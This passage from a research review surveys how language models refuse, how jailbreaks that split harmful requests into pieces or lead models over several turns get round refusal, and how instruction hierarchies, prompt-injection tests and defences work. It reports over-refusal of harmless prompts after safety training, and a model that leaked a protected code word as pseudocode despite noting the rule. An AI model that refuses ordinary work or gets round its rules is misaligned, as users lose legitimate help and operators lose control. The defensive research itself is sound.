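Studies of models' internal vectors support this distinction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found a direction for harmfulness that is separate from the one for refusal. Pushing a model's vectors along the harmfulness direction can make it interpret harmless instructions as harmful, but pushing them along the refusal direction tends not to reverse its judgement of whether an instruction is harmful. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the two directions are nearly independent in GPT-OSS models, with a cosine similarity of 0.16 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation).

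Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, studied a version of Llama 3 8B that saves time by skipping some of its later layers. A simple classifier could detect harmful requests fairly reliably from the vectors at layer 16. But of 200 harmful prompts, 62 registered as harmful at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer.

Li and Harris then restored one skipped layer at a time while the model read the prompt. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 reduced the rate of harmful answers from 50 to 22 per cent. Restoring layer 23 reduced it only to 47 per cent, and restoring layer 32 did not reduce it. Each restoration added one layer of computation, so the amount of computation cannot explain the difference. However, the experiment did not split requests into pieces.

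### How closely refusal follows wording

Training on openly harmful requests carries over only partly to requests that a model has to infer. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The original model responded safely to 72 per cent of stated requests, and both trained versions to 100 per cent. On requests that required inference, the rate of safe responses rose from 34 per cent to 82 in one version and 55 in the other. This gain required no added layers, but some of it may come from the models refusing more often in general, because the two versions also refused 41 and 36 per cent of harmless prompts, up from 2.

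Other experiments show more directly that wording affects refusals. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models learn to refuse harmless phrases that accompanied harmful requests in training. Models refused these phrases less often as the researchers reworded them to be less like the training examples. Several benchmarks cited in *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) also show models refusing safe prompts that contain alarming words.

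In tests on small models that separated harmful content from alarming words, Kwon (2026) found in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* that refusal depended mainly on the content, though the words had a smaller effect. In the study by Fu and colleagues, 54 per cent of the divided requests included at least one piece with some sign of harm, and the models often complied anyway. Models seem to need a fairly complete statement of the harmful request, not just a few suspicious words, before they refuse.

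### What else differed between the forms

The main weakness of this interpretation is that the pieces contain some of the information needed for a harmful answer, while the stated form contains only the request. A model can therefore fulfil a divided request largely by rearranging text it has just read, but must answer a stated request from its own knowledge. This difference could account for part of the 40-point drop at the first stage. A useful control would add an explicit statement of the request to the pieces. If the models then refused, the missing statement would be the likely cause of the failures.

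At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b identified only 75 per cent of the harmless requests when they were stated outright, compared with 95 to 100 per cent when it had to piece them together. It may have overlooked a single inserted sentence more easily than several related ones. Some of its responses to stated harmful requests may therefore have been safe only because it missed the request.

The three forms that require inference also differ in how many pieces they have and how those pieces fit together, so Fu and colleagues do not attribute differences between them to reasoning depth alone. Depth could also have an effect that does not show up in the fairly flat averages, if the longer forms happened to be easier to recognise as harmful in other ways.

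*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) describes a more balanced design for prompts that combine an image with text. The design pairs each of two scenes, one safe and one hazardous, with each of two requests, one to observe and one to act. Only one of the four combinations is unsafe, and neither the image nor the text alone is enough to identify it. A similar design for written requests would use every piece of a request in both harmless and harmful combinations.

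The use of a machine judge is a smaller problem. Two other models gave the same score as the original judge about 96 per cent of the time. They could share its mistakes, and no human checked the scores, but the errors would have to be very large to create the whole gap between stated and inferred requests. Without added text, that gap was 44 points (95 per cent confidence interval 40 to 48). When a different model wrote the pieces, GPT-oss-20b's rates of safe responses changed by only 3.4 points on average. The gap also appeared on HarmBench, where, at 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b gave safe responses to 91 per cent of stated requests and 68 to 71 per cent of inferred ones.

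### Newer models

Many of these 15 models now have successors. Chen and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on text that implies prejudice without stating it. Over several turns, the attacker asks the model to spell out what the text assumes about a group of people and then to draw further conclusions. The table gives the success rate for the version of the attack in which the attacker asks about presuppositions.

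| Model | Hate speech, direct prompt | Hate speech, attack | Discriminatory code, direct prompt | Discriminatory code, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 88 | 8 | 70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 12 | 74 | 2 | 54 |

These conversations show that newer models can still refuse a direct prompt and then produce similar material when the harm is implicit. They are not a replication, because the harms are different and the attack guides the model towards them over several turns. They also suggest that writing an inference down may not be enough to trigger a refusal, since the model had often stated the prejudiced assumption explicitly before giving its next answer.

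The problem also occurs with images. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) tested models on pictures and captions that are harmless separately but harmful together. The models interpreted each part reliably but failed to combine the two into a judgement of harm. Training on labelled examples greatly improved detection on similar data, but the improvement transferred poorly to other kinds of harm.

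## Conflicting instructions ranked by priority

Suppose the operator of the office assistant forbids it to send legal department files outside the firm, a user asks it to send one to a client, and an email in the inbox contains an instruction to forward the whole folder. AI developers train models to settle such conflicts with an instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. It ranks instructions by their source. In OpenAI's version, system messages from the model's provider come first, followed by the application developer's messages, then the user's messages, and finally the output of tools, which includes web pages and emails.

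*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule for resolving conflicts between instructions. The model starts with all possible responses and goes through the sources of instructions from highest to lowest priority. At each source, it keeps only the remaining responses that obey that source, unless none do, in which case it ignores the source. For example, if the system message says never to reveal the PIN 1234 and the user asks for it, no remaining response obeys the user, so the model refuses.

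When instructions are ranked by priority, jailbreaks and prompt injections are two versions of the same problem. In a jailbreak, the user's text overrides a higher-priority safety rule, and in a prompt injection, a tool's output overrides the user's or operator's instructions. In principle, a model can resist both by identifying where a piece of text came from and checking whether it conflicts with a higher-priority instruction, without having to recognise every trick.

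Whether a text is an instruction can depend on context. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an emailed question about when a company will release its next model. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the question is content to report. If the user wants the assistant to answer the emails, it becomes a request that conflicts with a system rule against sharing project details with outsiders.

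### ManyIH-Bench

Most tests of the hierarchy use two or three levels. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents will need many more. For example, a group chat may have administrators, moderators and ordinary members, and a coding agent may read several instruction files with different authority. The paper's benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. Each ranked instruction is labeled with a number the model can see, and the prompt includes the rule that the instruction with the lower number takes priority in a conflict.

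In 427 of the tasks, the model writes a short Python program and is given 12 style instructions. It should obey the six that win on priority and ignore the other six. The other 426 tasks use the prompts of 46 real agents, with an average of 12.8 instructions to obey and 6.6 to ignore. The conflicts are easy to see, and the priority numbers are random. A model passes a task only if it obeys every instruction it should obey and, in the programming tasks, its program works. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed. The last column is calculated from the other two.

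| Model | All tasks | Programming | Agent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.7 | 59.0 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.4 | 60.9 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 34.1 | 41.0 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.2 | 51.3 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.3 | 39.1 | 11 |

Newer models did no better on the programming tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 53.9 per cent of them, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 52.5 per cent and Claude Opus 5 passed 50.4 per cent, although the last two ran at a setting that makes answers more random.

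Some of the failures on agent prompts may be due to errors in the benchmark. Language models wrote the conflicting instructions for these tasks and their checks. A person reviewed 100 of the checks and found that 81 were faithful to the instruction, 11 were unclear and 8 were wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a score of about 80 per cent is attainable. But a task can contain several such checks, and one wrong check can make the whole task fail, so the highest attainable score on this half of the benchmark may be lower. The programming tasks avoid this problem because the researchers wrote those instructions and checks themselves.

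### Choosing the winners

One programming task is to compute hexagonal numbers. Three of its style instructions concern the licence notice: include the MIT licence (priority 1), include the Apache licence (2) or include no licence (10). Four concern variable names: at least three characters (3), at least five (5), exactly one (8) or at most two (11). The MIT instruction applies because the lowest number has the highest priority. The first two naming instructions are compatible and outrank the other two, which conflict with them, so both apply and every name needs at least five characters.

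Deciding which instruction wins only requires comparing priority numbers, and a circuit can compare every pair at once. Twelve instructions form only 66 pairs. To test whether one binary number is smaller than another, the circuit looks for a position where the first has a 0, the second has a 1 and all earlier digits agree. AND gates test every position in parallel, and an OR gate combines the results. An instruction wins if no conflicting instruction has a smaller number. The circuit's depth stays constant however many instructions there are, so the limit on what a model can compute in a single pass does not explain why models fail at this task.

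A hierarchy with longer chains of conflicts could run into the limit. Suppose A outranks B and B outranks C, and B conflicts with both of the others, which are compatible. A overrides B, so C still applies. Under Guo and colleagues' rule, whether an instruction applies can depend on which higher-ranked ones still apply, and so on up the ranking. If any instruction may conflict with any other, deciding which ones apply is a known P-complete problem (finding the lexicographically first maximal independent set), as hard as reasoning with Horn rules. But long chains of this kind can't arise among 12 instructions divided into four separate groups.

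A model also doesn't have to settle every conflict in the same pass. When it writes the licence notice, only the three licence instructions matter.

### Ranking instructions and obeying them

A low score can mean that a model chose the wrong instructions, or that it chose correctly but failed to obey all of them at once. Small lapses add up under all-or-nothing scoring. If a model had a 94 per cent chance of obeying each of six winning instructions, and lapses were independent, it would obey all six in 69 per cent of tasks. GPT-5.4 got the style entirely right in 68 per cent of the programming tasks. With 13 instructions and an 88 per cent chance of obeying each, a model would obey them all in 19 per cent of tasks, close to GPT-5.4's result on the agent prompts.

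To isolate the effect of ranking, Zhang and colleagues made three versions of the programming tasks. Each version had six winning instructions, but the total number of instructions was 6, 8 or 12, and every instruction had its own priority level. The average number of conflicts rose from 0 to 3.5 to 9.8. Across the models tested, accuracy fell at 11 of the 12 steps from one version to the next. The drop from 6 instructions to 12 ranged from 6.8 points for Qwen3.5-9B to 24.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

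Sonnet passed 39 per cent of the hardest version, so it must have passed about 63 per cent of the easiest. It therefore failed more than a third of the tasks without any conflict, and conflicts accounted for roughly 24 of the 61 points it lost on the hardest version. Ranking may not explain all 24 points, because the harder prompts were also about a third longer and contained instructions that the model had to read and then disregard. A useful control would keep all 12 instructions but label six of them as cancelled, so that the model would have nothing to compare.

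### Reasoning effort and priorities

GPT-5.4 passed 15.5 per cent of the programming tasks with no reasoning and 60.9 per cent at high effort. Its overall score was only 39.4 per cent because it did much worse on the agent prompts.

Two Claude models did worse at low reasoning effort than with reasoning off, then recovered at medium and high effort. Zhang and colleagues found that with reasoning off, these models worked through each conflict in the visible answer before writing any code. At low effort, they moved this work from the answer into their hidden reasoning. A run with reasoning off can therefore still contain a chain of thought, which makes it a poor test of what a model can do in a single pass.

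The gain for GPT-5.4 suggests that it can rank instructions but does not do so reliably unless it writes the steps down. Longer reasoning did not distinguish good models from bad ones. Qwen3.5-397B typically wrote about 7,000 tokens, many of them spent rechecking instructions without changing its answer, while GPT-5.4 typically wrote about 1,000.

### How the priorities are written

A circuit that compares numbers would give the same result however the prompt expressed the ranking. Zhang and colleagues replaced the small numbers with larger ones, such as 91 and 37, and told the models that the higher number takes priority. The order of priority did not change, but on the programming tasks GPT-5.4's score fell by 8.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 8.0, while Qwen3.5-122B's rose by 5.9.

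They then shifted each of these numbers by at most 3 without changing the order. Average scores moved by less than 5 points, but GPT-5.4's result switched between pass and fail on 16 per cent of the tasks. Some of this could be random variation between runs. But its result for following the style changed on 17 per cent of tasks, while its result for writing a working program changed on only 3 per cent. The instability is therefore mostly in the part of the task that depends on the priorities.

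*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, by Bolliger and Jäger (2026), reports that training on a five-level hierarchy raised the share of conflicts Llama 3.1 8B resolved correctly from 25 to 84 per cent. The trained model was right 72 per cent of the time when the levels were adjacent and 98 per cent when they were four apart. The training put extra weight on conflicts between distant levels, but a version without this weighting showed the same pattern. This is another departure from plain comparison, because comparing 1 with 2 is no harder than comparing 1 with 5. The model may have relied partly on wording instead, since a platform's policy and a tool's output are easier to tell apart than two sets of developer settings.

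### Where reasoning models go wrong

Kariyappa and Suh divide failures by stage. A model may overlook or misstate an instruction, identify both instructions but choose the wrong one, or choose correctly in its reasoning and then break the rule in its answer. They had a language model sort the failures of Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by reading their chains of thought, which may not fully reflect how the models reached their answers.

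The researchers placed 0, 4 or 8 harmless exchanges between a system instruction and the user message that conflicted with it. On formatting rules, failures generally became more common as the number of exchanges increased. Qwen mostly chose the wrong instruction when the two were adjacent, and increasingly overlooked the system instruction when they were far apart. On requests for protected information, Qwen also tended to choose the wrong instruction, while Claude tended to reason correctly and then break the rule. In one such failure, the model noted that it must not reveal a code word, then rewrote its instructions as pseudocode that included the code word.

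A simpler experiment shows that a model can recognise a conflict and still fail to act on it. The system message told Gemma to respond only in English, and the last user message asked for French. As the number of exchanges between the two messages grew from one to eight, the share of answers in English fell from 62 per cent to zero. But when the experimenters asked Gemma whether the user's message conflicted with a higher instruction, it almost always answered correctly. Asking this also told Gemma that some instructions outrank others, so the two conditions aren't perfectly matched, but the answers show that it could still find the old rule and apply the ranking.

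The researchers used this ability as a defence. When a model reviewed its own draft and rewrote it if necessary, violations of formatting rules fell by 81 to 99 per cent in Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The review helped less against an attacker that could revise its message up to eight times, cutting successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by 30 per cent. Checking the input for conflicts and warning the model cut them by 45 per cent. The input check had flagged the conflict in almost all the attacks that still succeeded.

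### Training on conflicts

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions, such as a system message that requires the word "kiwi" and a user message meant to prevent it. They kept the tasks simple so that the model would be rewarded for respecting the hierarchy and not for solving puzzles. A short program graded every answer. During training, a second model wrote the conflicting messages, tested them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them.

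Average robustness rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent across 16 tests, including some unlike the training tasks. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent. The model also resisted 100 per cent of the attacks in an internal set of prompt injections, up from 44 per cent. These gains required no extra layers, as was also true of Yin and colleagues' refusal training.

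A model can also learn to refuse any prompt that looks like the training examples. The researchers therefore included harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones, such as asking for a password that is not confidential. Without these, the model scored 61 per cent instead of 77 for helpfulness on safety-related conversations. Even with them, its answers to ordinary questions were preferred to those of an older model, o1, 66 per cent of the time, down from 71.

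People who could refine their attempts still got the trained model to break its rules on 11.7 per cent of tasks, compared with 36.2 per cent before training. An automated attacker trained against the finished model succeeded increasingly often as the attacker's training continued.

The choice of conflicts also matters. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of instructions that each apply to the text of the other. In one pair, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside tags, and the user tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The model has to follow the system message, which has higher priority, and treat the user's message as data.

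Few real prompts look like this, but training on 9,544 such pairs improved two small models on realistic conflicts. Performance under conflict, as a percentage of performance without it, rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B. The researchers did not test attacks designed to defeat the trained models.

### Marking the source inside the network

The hierarchy only works if the model can identify the source of each piece of text. Chat software marks the source with special tokens between messages, but models also infer it from style. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) removed all the markers from a conversation and found that a model's internal vectors still distinguished the user's words from the model's own reasoning. An attacker who imitates the style of a trusted source may therefore gain some of its authority.

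Several designs label every token with its source instead. The application sets these labels, so an attacker can't forge them by typing. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the vector of each data token by turning each pair of numbers (a, b) into (−b, a). The word "send" therefore has a different vector in an email than in an instruction.

The researchers trained six models this way on ordinary examples without attacks. The average success rate of one collection of injections hidden in text fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent, but the rate did not change on a test of simple rules that users tried to break. When they gave the injected words the vectors of instructions, the model obeyed those words almost twice as often, so the rotation itself was protecting the model.

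A priority label added only at the input can fade in later layers. In *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, Kariyappa and Suh (2025) therefore added a vector for each token's priority at every layer. They compared this method with marker tokens and with a vector added only at the input, and trained all three in the same way on preferred answers. The table gives the success rate, in per cent, of an automated search that used the model's weights to find inputs that made the model print a fixed phrase.

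| Model | Marker tokens | Vector at the input | Vector at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

The extra vectors increase the size of Llama 3.1 8B by only 0.005 per cent and add no layers. They make the priority available at every stage, so the network does not have to carry it forward from the input. These labels can also make a model less likely to refuse harmless requests. When Bolliger and Jäger removed the input vectors from one version of their five-level model, it refused 58 per cent of harmless prompts instead of 2 per cent, while its accuracy on conflicting instructions fell only from 72 to 68 per cent.

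Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, also change the attention scores. Their network subtracts a learned amount from the score whenever the user's text or the model's answer attends to untrusted text, whereas Guardieiro and colleagues boosted attention to an operator's rules. Zhang, Huang and Gu report attack success rates near zero, even for attacks optimised against the design.

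But in their training data, only the injected instruction carried the untrusted label, while the text around it counted as permitted. In a real application, emails arrive without the injected sentence marked, so the application would have to label the whole email as untrusted. If the network then gives little attention to the email, it will have difficulty summarising it.
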